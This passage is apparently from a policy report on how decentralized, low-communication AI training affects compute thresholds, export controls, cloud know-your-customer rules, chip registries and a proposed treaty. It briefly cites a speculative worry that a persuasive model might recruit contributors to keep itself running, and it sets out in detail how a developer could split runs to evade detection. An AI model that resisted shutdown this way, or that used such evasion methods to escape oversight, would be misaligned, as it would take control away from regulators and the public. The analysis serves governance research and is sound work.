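- The developer wants to finish within about 18 months.

The last assumption reflects a modest goal, since Seferis and Fist don't think anyone can make evasion impossible. They would count it as a success if a developer trying to avoid detection needed at least three years, because the frontier would have advanced by then and governments would have had time to respond.

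Seferis and Fist say that most of the data already exist but the reporting is only partly in place, which they consider mainly a political problem. China, the EU and the United States would have to cooperate, because otherwise a developer could use providers in different jurisdictions.

The limit of ten providers is plausible for frontier runs that need an enormous cluster, but it may not hold for a dispersed run, which could use many smaller providers. Seferis and Fist based their view of decentralized training on models with up to a billion parameters. Covenant-72B is 72 times that size, and it used an average of only 17 nodes, so a modest cloud company could have supplied several of them.

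Finding the developer also depends on each provider recognizing a training job. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) warns that the defence against structuring fails if customers can pass off training as something else. But it also points out that training needs roughly three times as much computation per token as inference. Training has to run the model and then calculate how to adjust it, and the second step takes about twice as many operations as the first. The extra computation uses energy, which the provider can measure.

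Regulators can't reliably detect a training run split between cloud providers today, mainly because nobody has set up the necessary reporting. With that reporting in place, stopping such a run would be easy, because each provider could close the customer's account.

### What an unregistered run would cost

Verification researchers worry most that a developer could avoid cloud providers by buying chips and placing them in many small facilities. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that inspections for undeclared clusters become harder as training spreads over many smaller sites. Ansari calls this the strongest sceptical position in the literature and warns that if distributed training keeps scaling, frontier runs could become physically undetectable within a decade.

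Rahman estimated what such a run would cost a well-funded developer under a proposed international treaty with the strictest registration limit in the literature. In this scenario, every site stays below that limit, and the sites communicate at 100 Mbps, slower than the average US home download speed. Rahman's simulator searched for the cheapest hardware that could reach each target within two years.

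| Target | Hardware cost | Operations performed | Quality-adjusted compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^24 FLOP | $1.6 million | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 FLOP | $31 million | 2.7 × 10^25 | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 FLOP | $3.8 billion | 2.5 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The targets are not raw operations. They are the compute that would have the same effect in a single cluster, after subtracting what the dispersed run wastes through infrequent and compressed communication. (The operations column divides Rahman's result for each target by the simulator's efficiency estimate.) Quality-adjusted compute also takes account of the model's size. Small sites have little memory, which pushes the developer towards a model that is too small for the amount of training it gets. For the most expensive run, the calculation is

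2.5 × 10^26 × 0.39 × 0.21 ≈ 2.1 × 10^25.

The developer would therefore spend $3.8 billion on its model, while a single cluster could train a well-proportioned model of about the same quality with a twelfth of the operations. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, released in 2023, is also 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Algorithms have improved since then, so a developer in 2026 would get a better model from the same compute, but so would every competitor.

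Raising the target from 10^25 to 10^26 multiplies the hardware cost by more than 120 but only triples the quality-adjusted compute.

Rahman considers the quality adjustment too harsh for models that are only moderately small, since developers often choose small models to reduce running costs. That objection is reasonable for the cheaper training runs, but the most expensive one would train its model on 51 times the recommended amount of data for its size. Rahman also assumes that the developer has tens of trillions of unique tokens, more than anyone has assembled from the open web.

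The two-year limit makes the runs look cheaper as well. A very long run is usually a mistake, because a competitor can start later with better chips and methods and still finish first. Rahman uses a formula for the longest sensible run,

T = 1 ÷ (growth in hardware efficiency + growth in software efficiency + growth in spending).

At today's growth rates, T is about four and a half months. It reaches about two years only if the treaty has already slowed progress enormously. Rahman says that six-month runs would still exceed the relevant thresholds by wide margins. That can't be true of each run in the table measured against its own target, because the runs only just meet their targets in two years, and the same hardware would do about a quarter of the work in six months. To meet the same target within four and a half months, a developer would need at least five times as much hardware.

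The figures are also extrapolations from much smaller experiments. Halving the simulator's assumed efficiency wouldn't change the basic result for the $1.6 million and $31 million runs, because many organizations could still afford them. But the quality figures depend on a formula fitted to models trained with up to about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and Rahman says those figures could be too high or too low.

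As with Epoch AI's sixfold penalty, the wasted operations count towards a legal threshold, so a dispersed run reaches it sooner. Rahman's $3.8 billion dispersed run would use two and a half times California's threshold. A single cluster could produce a model of the same quality with 2.1 × 10^25 operations, which is far below the threshold.

If wasted operations count, crossing California's threshold also costs less than $3.8 billion. Rahman's results include a $441 million run equivalent to a single-cluster run of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Its efficiency is only about 15%, so it would perform around 2.5 × 10^26 operations, which is also over the threshold. The $3.8 billion pays for a better model, which an evader would presumably want.

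A regulator is more likely to notice a larger purchase. A developer buying billions of dollars' worth of chips would probably have to use the suppliers that Heim and Pilz want governments to watch. A $31 million purchase would be tiny compared with the total value of the million or so chips that may have no traceable owner. For a run of that size, the detection part of step 3 may well be true already, at least if the developer can keep its staff quiet for two years.

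A hidden developer would still be fairly easy to stop once a regulator identified it, because it would have managers, bank accounts and equipment that the authorities could seize. But finding one site might not be enough. Rahman notes that a regulator might be unable to prove that the site belonged to a larger run.

### Networks with no owner

Open networks, by contrast, are easy to detect because strangers have to know about them to contribute. Pluralis showed its run on a public dashboard, and Covenant-72B's contributors recorded their participation on a blockchain. Officials could even join such a network themselves, but they might not be able to stop it.

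Kryś and colleagues discuss this as "shutdownability". They point out that governments still have something to control even when a model's weights are open, because running the model for many people takes specialized chips that usually sit in big data centres. A true peer-to-peer network could leave governments no such place to intervene.

Long calls this the "No-Off Problem". To shut down a profitable network, existing contributors would have to leave together and newcomers would have to turn down the chance to join. Long also raises a more speculative danger, that a model good at influencing people might recruit new contributors to keep itself running.

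A government would find it much harder to suppress a finished model than to stop a training run. At 16 bits per parameter, a model the size of Covenant-72B takes up about 144 gigabytes, which would fit on two H100s. If the weights are public, almost anyone with a small server can keep a copy. Training needs many more machines working together for weeks or months. INTELLECT-1 became unstable when a third of its nodes dropped out together, so a government might interrupt a similar run by persuading or forcing that many contributors to leave, though the remaining contributors could start again.

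Long suggested that outsiders might derail a dangerous run by submitting bad updates. This now looks less promising than it did in 2024, since the Covenant-72B run tested updates before accepting them. Pressuring those who supply the hardware seems more practical for now. The Covenant-72B run used the work of only about 17 nodes per round on average, and at least some contributors like these probably rent their chips from companies that can cut them off. A network of thousands of home computers would be much harder to pressure, but nobody has trained a large model on one.

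Long nevertheless argues that decentralized training would make advanced AI safer overall. One reason is that companies that fear falling behind may neglect safety, whereas a network could gather more compute than any company and give everyone a reason to cooperate. This depends on networks overtaking the companies, and until they do, a network is another competitor. The largest network so far was probably thousands of times slower than a frontier data centre.

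Long also argues that making training data and methods public would remove the risk of hidden dangerous behaviour, whether planted or overlooked. Publishing them would help outsiders look for sabotage, but it can't eliminate the risk, because companies know what they trained their own models on and still find behaviour they didn't expect.

The third reason is control over changes. Since no one could extract the complete model, contributors would have to agree before anyone removed its safeguards. This might prevent some misuse if it worked, but Long left the technical details to later work. It is also hard to reconcile with the argument from openness, because outside researchers couldn't take a copy of the model to study.

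A bigger difficulty is that the people voting on safeguards would also earn money from the model, and those who supplied more compute would have more influence. Long says contributors might refuse to switch off a dangerous model because of this financial interest. The same interest could lead them to reject a costly safeguard.

Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether decentralized AI is good or bad overall. They want researchers to measure its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what people can already do with other models. As long as better open-weight models are available, both this added danger and the harm from being unable to switch off a network are small.

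Existing networks have organizers whom regulators could target. Covenant AI's departure from Bittensor gives some idea of what removing an organizer might achieve. Work continued after the company left, but the model that followed was much smaller than Covenant-72B. The departure seems to have set the network back without shutting it down, although Covenant AI left voluntarily and no government was trying to stop those who stayed.

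## What dispersed training does to chip export controls

An unidentified developer can ignore a compute threshold, but it still needs chips. Export controls restrict the supply of chips, so they can slow a developer down even if no official knows what it is training.

### Limiting chips and triggering duties

A compute threshold attaches duties to any training run above a certain size but doesn't limit the number of such runs, while an export control limits how many good chips a country can obtain. For example, under the US licensing policy of January 2026, a chip's total shipments to China and Macau can't exceed 50% of its shipments to customers in the United States (Federal Register, 2026).

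Dispersed training doesn't reduce the arithmetic that a model requires, and it usually adds to it. Suppose a developer wants a model that a single cluster could train with 10^26 FLOP. Running at 30% of full speed, the cluster would need about 39,000 H100s for 100 days. If a dispersed run is only 40% as efficient, which is about what Rahman's simulator gave for a run of this size, the developer needs

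1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 times as many chip-hours.

That means nearly 100,000 H100s for 100 days, or the original 39,000 for about eight months.

Dispersed training can turn many small clusters into one large one. A country might have 120,000 chips divided equally among 12 sites, each of which could train a model on its own 10,000 chips. If the sites worked together at 40% efficiency, they could train one model as if on a single cluster of 48,000 chips. The largest possible training run would be almost five times larger, but the country's chips would do 60% less useful work.

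A developer might accept this trade to get one very good model. But it also needs the same chips to run experiments and serve the finished model to users, so a shortage still hurts it. Kryś and colleagues expect export controls to stay relevant for much the same reason.

The controls can't stop China from carrying out any particular run, though. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two estimates of the country's computing power. One adds up chip shipments, smuggling, domestic production and rented Western capacity to get about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. The other infers the total from how Chinese AI companies use their chips and comes to 2.8 million. A tenth of the lower figure, at 40% efficiency, could match a single-cluster run of almost 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. Export controls therefore can't keep every Chinese developer below 10^26 FLOP, and they make more sense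 as a limit on how many such runs China can carry out.

### Controls on fast links

The argument that decentralized training makes regulation pointless is stronger against controls on how quickly chips can exchange data. The original US rule, from October 2022, covered only chips that had both high processing speed and links to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which had slower links. The US government dropped the link-speed test when it updated the rule a year later.

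By then, Chinese companies had bought many of these chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 H800s in a single cluster and wrote software to make up for the slower links. This is evidence that good engineering can weaken a limit on link speed even without dispersed training.

Low-communication training would weaken such a limit somewhat further. DiLoCo reduces the traffic between nodes, but the 2022 limit mainly affected the links between chips inside each node, and those chips still have to exchange data constantly if the model is too large for one chip. Low-communication training would do much more to weaken a control on the equipment that connects separate servers or buildings. Kryś and colleagues suggest that export controls could instead focus on networking equipment inside the node and on the speed of the chips' memory.

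The US policy of January 2026 already includes a threshold for memory speed. According to the Compute Law Blog, a chip qualifies for case-by-case review, instead of near-certain refusal, if its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second and its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000. TPP is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000. Dispersed training does not get around either limit, because spreading chips over more sites doesn't make any of them faster.

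### Older, mixed and scattered chips

Dispersed training could also use chips that would add little to an ordinary cluster. Suppose a developer has 1,000 H100s and 1,000 older chips that are a third as fast. If every chip gets the same amount of work and they all synchronize after each step, the H100s are idle most of the time. The whole group does the work of about 670 H100s, so the developer would train faster with the H100s alone.

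If each chip instead does as much work as it can between synchronizations, the group can match up to 1,330 H100s. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo allows something like this.

This would be a real gain for a country with several generations of chips from different manufacturers. Older chips use more electricity for the same work, but China has abundant energy, according to *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026). The older chips' limited memory is a bigger obstacle.

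But combining sites doesn't make up for having too few chips. The Huawei data centre that Cottier and Bye examined is one of the largest in China by AI computing capacity. Using satellite images, they estimate that it has about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world. Matching Colossus 2 would take about 14 such sites if they worked together perfectly, or about 36 at 40% efficiency, and Huawei would still have to make the chips for all of them.

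There is little public evidence that Chinese developers are training leading models this way. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a blog post from a technology vendor, describes a computing network that China activated in December 2025. It reportedly connects 40 cities and achieves 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. That figure may not hold for training a large model, and it doesn't show that anyone has trained one on the network. The network also has about 34,000 miles of optical fibre, so its efficiency is weak evidence of how well training would work over ordinary internet connections.

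### How Chinese developers get around the controls

Chinese developers have several ways to get compute, or to need less of it, that don't depend on dispersed training. People often cite these as proof that export controls are futile.

**Smuggling.** Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of the country's total compute. Trade records offer some support for smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. This is a serious failure of enforcement, but a smuggled chip works in an ordinary cluster, where it would be 2.5 times as useful as in a decentralized network with 40% efficiency.

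Chips made in China reduce the country's dependence on American suppliers, whether developers keep them at one site or spread them across several. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that the January policy would let China buy just under a million of Nvidia's H200 chips. The paper puts this at more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to produce in 2026, which implies expected domestic production of less than half a million.

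**Efficient software.** In written testimony to a congressional committee, Chan attributed China's focus on efficient models partly to limited access to large-scale compute and capital. For example, the Chinese company Z.AI built its GLM-5.4 model on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and says it performs as well as models with two to three trillion. More efficient software lets developers do more with each chip, including American competitors who adopt the same methods.

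**Rented foreign data centres.** EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) reports an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that China could have remote access to about a million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, with a range of 680,000 to 1.46 million. ChinaTalk's total already includes some rented capacity, so adding the two figures would count some of it twice.

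The delay in sending data between China and a foreign data centre doesn't seem to be much of a barrier to Chinese companies using rented chips for large training runs. When all the chips for a run are in the same foreign data centre, they communicate as quickly as in any other cluster. A ChinaTalk article argued that the delay would prevent such runs. A reader replied that it shouldn't matter much for training, and that rules against sending Chinese users' data abroad were probably a bigger barrier.

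Chinese developers may have had little reason to try dispersed training while they could rent a whole data centre. The US government has now made renting harder.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, concluded in 2009 that its export rules did not cover providing computing power remotely. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips that it couldn't import. It could not avoid the controls by buying chips through a foreign subsidiary, because the licence requirement also covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. BIS confirmed this in guidance described in Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered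 Entities* (2026).

BIS began mapping these legal rentals in the summer of 2026, after Moonshot's Kimi K3 model drew attention to them, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*. The new rule followed in November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how it works:

- Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to certain companies.
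- These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
- Compute counts as significant above 12 million units of aggregate TPP.
- The rule applies worldwide. It also covers chips that are already abroad if a later transfer or change of use puts them to work for such customers above the limit.
- Data centres that were already serving these customers have 90 days to get a licence, which gives them until 17 February 2027.

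Each H100 has a TPP of about 16,000, so 750 of them would reach the limit. In 100 days at 30% of full speed, they could perform about 2 × 10^24 operations, four times as many as were used to train Covenant-72B. The rule therefore allows fairly large runs, though nothing close to the frontier.

It also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. US-based companies are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) adds that the remote-access limit doesn't apply to recommendation systems for online shops and social media.

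Moonshot is particularly exposed. It rents its training compute and favours overseas providers, according to *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026). If it loses overseas computing power entirely, it expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, according to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026).

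This is still a forecast, since the 90 days haven't ended. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that dispersed training makes export controls pointless. If Moonshot could easily replace a foreign data centre by connecting scattered chips, losing access shouldn't double its release time. Moonshot may not have seriously tried this, and it would still be releasing new models. But an extra six months per model would be a substantial success for a control meant to cause delay.

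The Business Times' other example, Z.AI, is weaker evidence about chips. Z.AI missed the planned November release of its GLM-5.5 model. One source partly attributed the delay to better safeguards against distillation, training a model on the answers of a more capable one. The new rule could push the release into 2027, but it didn't cause the original delay.

### Whether the rule can reach small hosts

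A Chinese developer might try to stay below the limit by renting a little compute from each of many data centres. The rule partly addresses this. According to Morrison Foerster, it counts "linked data centers" together if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole". If a cloud company spread one customer's training run over several of its own sites, those sites would probably count together.

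Independent hosts are much harder to cover. Someone who rents out a single node of eight H100s supplies about 1% of the limit, and might not know who the customer is or that other hosts are working on the same run. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes a requirement for "robust due diligence" on customers, including their indirect owners. A large data centre can do that, but a person with one server probably can't. If the run belongs to an open network with no company behind it, there may be no customer with a headquarters.

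The largest decentralized run so far would not have reached the rule's limit. A full round of Covenant-72B used 160 B200s, which have roughly the peak speed of 360 H100s. Even if BIS had counted all the nodes together, a Chinese company could have rented every one and used less than half the limit.

Larger runs would need far more hosts than Covenant-72B, which averaged about 17 nodes. At 40% efficiency, matching a single-cluster run of 10^25 FLOP in 100 days would take about 13 data centres, each just below the limit. A determined company could probably arrange that through intermediaries. Matching a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 130 such data centres, or about 12,000 hosts with eight H100s each.

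BIS could lower the limit. Tang and Tran report that several members of an expert working group thought thresholds might need to be ten times lower if a developer could split its work among ten clusters. For this rule, that would mean a limit of about 75 H100s. Finding split runs would also require cloud providers to compare activity across accounts, which would mostly affect academics, startups and other lawful users. Some members replied that a well-chosen threshold could still exclude ordinary cloud users, because frontier training takes far more compute than they use.

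The penalties also work better against large providers. Data centres that keep serving Chinese customers without a licence may "face future export restrictions", which is a serious threat to any company that plans to buy the next generation of chips. Someone who already owns eight GPUs and doesn't want more has much less to lose. The US government can put pressure on countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from them, but that is a clumsy way to deter one small host.

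Developers who lose access to foreign data centres may buy chips instead of turning to dispersed training. Tang and Tran expect tighter limits on cloud access to push some of them towards such purchases, including through smugglers. Buying chips seems more likely for a frontier developer, which could put them in an ordinary cluster and avoid the losses from dispersal.

### Which controls keep their force

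Dispersed training does the most damage to controls on the links between nodes and to rental limits based on how much compute one site provides. A developer can already train small and medium-sized models without fast links between nodes, and could stay below the November limit while doing so. Limits on the number of chips, their speed and their memory remain mostly effective, because a dispersed run needs at least as many chips as an ordinary one.

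Those limits work only while governments maintain them. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. Even the sale of about one million H200s that Tang and Tran discuss would provide the combined peak speed of almost 3,000 networks the size of the one that trained Covenant-72B.

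## Moving regulation to chips, memory, cloud providers and insiders

A dispersed run needs chips, more sites than an ordinary run, and usually more people. Some governance researchers therefore accept much of the futility argument but conclude that regulation can still work by other means. If officials can't rely on noticing one enormous building, they can regulate what a dispersed run still needs, such as chips, memory and rented computing power, and reward insiders for reporting the run.

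Rahman found that a developer could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold using sites too small to require registration, and recommended keeping the thresholds and adding controls on hardware.

### Registering every cluster above 16 H100s

The strictest scheme is a treaty drafted by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Rahman also works. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is meant to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans until people know how to do it safely. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require its approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

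To enforce this, the treaty would require every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a facility the coalition knows about and monitors. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters and submit a register of their locations, chip types, serial numbers and network links. They would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to installation. Owners could keep their chips, though some would have to move them into a larger data centre and use them remotely.

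The limit of 16 is a compromise. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s could reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would take two years to reach 10^24, so a single unregistered site would be too slow for most prohibited training. Very few individuals own that many, since they cost about $500,000 in 2025. A lower limit would be even harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think governments could find clusters of 10,000 chips fairly easily, but they are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find.

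Dispersed training removes much of the protection that slow training provides. Using two sites can nearly halve the training time, and Rahman's $31 million run, which matches a single-cluster run of 10^25 FLOP, uses 34 sites. The treaty forbids this, because it treats chips "networked to perform workloads together" as one cluster even if they are far apart. But MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) points out that a ban may not be enforceable. An inspector who found 16 H100s at one site would see nothing illegal, and the owner could deny that they belonged to a larger cluster.

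### The memory limit

The treaty originally measured a cluster only by its speed, and Rahman found the same weakness in every other registration limit proposed or enacted so far. Slower chips can have as much memory as faster ones. Nvidia's older A100 is about a third as fast as an H100, but both can have 80 GB. A site could therefore hold 50 A100s, with 4,000 GB of memory in total, and stay just below the speed limit of 16 H100s, which have only 1,280 GB.

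Memory matters because DiLoCo requires each node to hold the whole model and the working data for training it. According to Rahman, an unregistered node could hold a model of up to about 240 billion parameters under the speed limit alone, but only about 91 billion if its memory were also limited to 1,280 GB.

Suppose a developer wants to use 10^25 FLOP. Rearranging the usual rule of thumb shows how much data each model would need:

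tokens = FLOP ÷ (6 × parameters).

The 240-billion-parameter model would train on about 7 trillion tokens, or 29 per parameter, and the 91-billion-parameter model on 18 trillion, or about 200 per parameter. A common guideline is that around 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of training compute, so the smaller model would get about ten times that. The developer could instead split a larger model between nodes in a pipeline, but that also wastes compute.

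Rahman therefore proposed also requiring registration for any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, however slow its chips are. Scher and colleagues' draft now includes this limit. Rahman estimates that it would force an evader to use about five times as many nodes to train a model of the same quality, and would raise the cost of a 10^25 FLOP model by about 50%. That increase would bring the cost of the $31 million run to about $46 million.

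The cost rises less than the number of nodes because each node has fewer chips. For example, the limit allows 16 A100s per node instead of 50, so five times as many nodes would need only 1.6 times as many chips.

These estimates depend on the type of chip and the connection speed. Rahman's main scenario assumes 100 Mbps. At 1 Gbps, Rahman's cheapest way to reach 10^25 FLOP is to put 16 H100s at each of 16 sites, for $12.9 million. Each site would have exactly 1,280 GB of memory, so the new limit wouldn't apply. Rahman's cheapest configurations for 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP also have 16 H100s per site and would remain unregistered.

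So the memory limit closes the gap for cheap chips with a lot of memory, but it doesn't stop small groups of H100s from training together. For those groups, the limit mostly makes the model worse or the network larger.

Rahman expects the limit to affect few other people, since a standard server with eight H100s has only 640 GB. The limit will affect more people as chips improve. Covenant AI expected each participant to supply at least eight B200s, which are about as fast as 18 H100s, so the original speed limit would already have required those participants to register.

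### Keeping track of chips

A chip registry would record who has each AI chip, when it changes hands and when somebody scraps it. Officials wouldn't need to know what a chip was used for, so a registry should work just as well when the chips are scattered. Dispersal even helps regulators a little, because a developer who spreads out training needs extra chips and has to obtain them without leaving a record.

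No comprehensive registry exists yet, and a partial one might miss the runs that matter. Rahman's $31 million run uses only 544 chips. A registry that covered 99% of the world's roughly 20 million advanced AI chips would still miss about 200,000. Newer training methods can use a mixture of chips, so a developer could also add old, unregistered chips to registered ones.

Officials would also have to check that registered chips are where their owners say they are. One method is to measure how long a chip takes to answer a message. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so

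maximum distance in km = 300 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2.

A chip that answers in 2 milliseconds must be within 300 km of the server. If a smuggler had moved it from Singapore to Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, a server in Singapore would wait at least 25 milliseconds for the answer. The smuggler could make the chip seem farther away by delaying its answer, but couldn't make it seem closer without copying the chip's key.

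Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to show that a chip has left the country. But finding an illegal site would take other evidence, because a circle with a 20-mile radius covers more than 1,200 square miles. Rahman points out that many chips going silent would also alert the authorities.

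Nvidia already has a limited version. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software. Neoclouds are cloud companies that buy Nvidia's chips and rent out their computing power. *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) says the software combines data from the servers with signal delays and covers more than 100,000 GPUs. That is about half a percent of the world's advanced AI chips. Voltgrid News adds that Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement.

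Time-limited licences would be a stronger control. Each chip would need a digital licence to run, and its owner would have to renew it regularly with the authorities. An undeclared chip, wherever it was, would stop working when its licence expired.

Ansari describes a design in which many small security circuits on each chip would use up an allowance as the chip worked. Each circuit would contain fewer than 40,000 transistors, and even 10,000 of them would take up less than 1% of an H100. Splitting a training run among sites wouldn't avoid the limit, because the run would still use up its chips' allowances. However, nobody has built a working prototype, and most chips already in use couldn't be converted.

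Rahman also discusses a mechanism that would allow high-speed communication only within an approved group of chips, and argues that it would block the communication between nodes that DiLoCo depends on. This seems doubtful, because DiLoCo is designed to work without high-speed links between nodes. To block DiLoCo, the mechanism would have to restrict slow connections as well, which would interfere with most ordinary uses of a server.

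### Information from cloud providers

A developer who rents chips doesn't have to hide a purchase, but the cloud provider records every hour of use. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023), a submission to the US Commerce Department, explains how a know-your-customer scheme could use these records. The provider would multiply a customer's chip-hours by the speed of the chips to calculate the maximum number of operations the customer could have performed. It would issue warnings as that number approached a set threshold, for example at 50% and 80%. If the customer reached the threshold without passing an identity check, the provider would cut off access.

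Heim and Egan also want providers to ask who ultimately owns a customer, so that a developer can't hide behind a shell company. An advantage of cloud controls is that a provider can stop the service at any time, whereas a government has little influence over how an exported chip is used.

The weakness is compute structuring, or splitting work among providers to stay below the threshold. A customer who divided 1.2 × 10^26 operations equally among three providers would reach only 40% of a 10^26 threshold at each, below even the first warning. Heim and Egan suggest that providers share information about customers who are approaching the threshold. The providers could use private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers on both lists without revealing the others. To catch a customer who split the work equally among ten providers, though, the lists would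 have to include anyone above about 10% of the threshold.

Low-communication training makes some of Heim and Egan's other warning signs less useful. In 2023, they expected a large training customer to need more than 10,000 chips in one fast cluster, and noted that renting even 512 usually meant negotiating with the provider. A dispersed run could rent much smaller groups of chips and wouldn't need fast links between the groups. Its total chip-hours would still be large, so billing records remain useful if somebody adds them up.

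Ansari rates collecting billing records as possible today and checking identities as achievable in the near term. Software can also identify training jobs from their power use and network traffic. It was 95% accurate in cooperative tests, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers trying to disguise their work. It is less accurate when customers split training between providers.

Nvidia now asks neoclouds for lists of their customers and how much capacity each one needs before allocating chips, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report in The Information. Nvidia has not published the requirements. Since it supplies many competing clouds, it could in principle notice the same customer on several lists. There is no public evidence that it looks for split training runs, and customers' plans are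 a poor substitute for records of what they used.

None of this covers a developer who owns the chips. Strict rules in one country may also send customers to another. Heim and Egan warn that American providers might move ownership of their foreign data centres to avoid the rules.

### Insiders, money and inspections

Training runs need people to buy, install and repair chips, and any of those people might report an unauthorized run. Rahman wants a programme to reward such whistleblowers, modelled on one at the US Securities and Exchange Commission that pays people between 10% and 30% of the penalties that result from their information and protects them against retaliation. No such programme exists yet for unauthorized training runs.

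Rahman argues that dispersal makes such rewards more effective because a developer needs more staff to run many sites than to run one. If n people know about a run and each independently has a probability p of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each person independently has a 1% chance of revealing the secret, the chance that at least one does is about 40% for 50 people and more than 99% for 500. The 1% is invented, and colleagues who share a motive or fear the same boss don't decide independently. But the calculation shows why secrecy gets much harder as an organization grows.

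Smaller runs may not need such a large organization. MIRI describes a network of tens of thousands of nodes, with technicians visiting each one. In Rahman's later paper, a run of 10^25 FLOP needs only 34 nodes, which a small, trusted team could probably maintain. Even with five times as many, some workers might only know that they had installed a few legal servers in an office. They would have nothing to report unless they knew about the other sites.

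Investigators can also trace a developer's spending on chips, premises and electricity. Rahman compares splitting these purchases to splitting bank deposits to avoid anti-money-laundering reports. Governments already have many of the powers needed to examine company records, though they don't routinely use them to look for hidden training. Rahman expects a private company to have trouble hiding a purchase worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. This argument is less convincing for a $31 million run, because an investigator would first need a reason to suspect the buyer.

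Once investigators suspect a site, they could inspect it at short notice. From 2011 to 2022, an arrangement between the United States and Russia allowed 18 such inspections of nuclear facilities a year, but AI has no equivalent. Dispersed developers are particularly at risk from inspections because logs or network addresses at one site could lead investigators to the rest. But newer training methods can tolerate the loss of nodes, so the remaining sites could keep working or destroy evidence. Rahman therefore recommends inspecting all the suspected sites at the same time.

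### Why slowing or watching the internet would fail

Rahman rejects the two measures that act most directly on dispersed training. One is a cap on internet speeds, which would raise an evader's costs. In Rahman's simulator, the cheapest run of 10^25 FLOP costs $31 million at 100 Mbps, $119 million at 30 Mbps and $2.8 billion at 10 Mbps. But 30 Mbps is only about a tenth of the average American download speed, so an effective cap would slow down almost everyone. If households could keep their current speeds, evaders could hide among them, and a faster connection costs almost nothing compared with a node worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

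Monitoring internet traffic would be less intrusive but would detect very little. Most traffic is encrypted, so a regulator could see only how much data each site sends and where it goes. A training run above 10^25 FLOP can use less than 40 Mbps per node, which a household could easily exceed. An evader could also disguise the traffic by varying its speed, adding pauses or routing it through other servers.

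Rahman rated each measure on how well it would work if a government managed to introduce it:

| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory limit of 1,280 GB | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
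| Bandwidth caps | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Traffic monitoring | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

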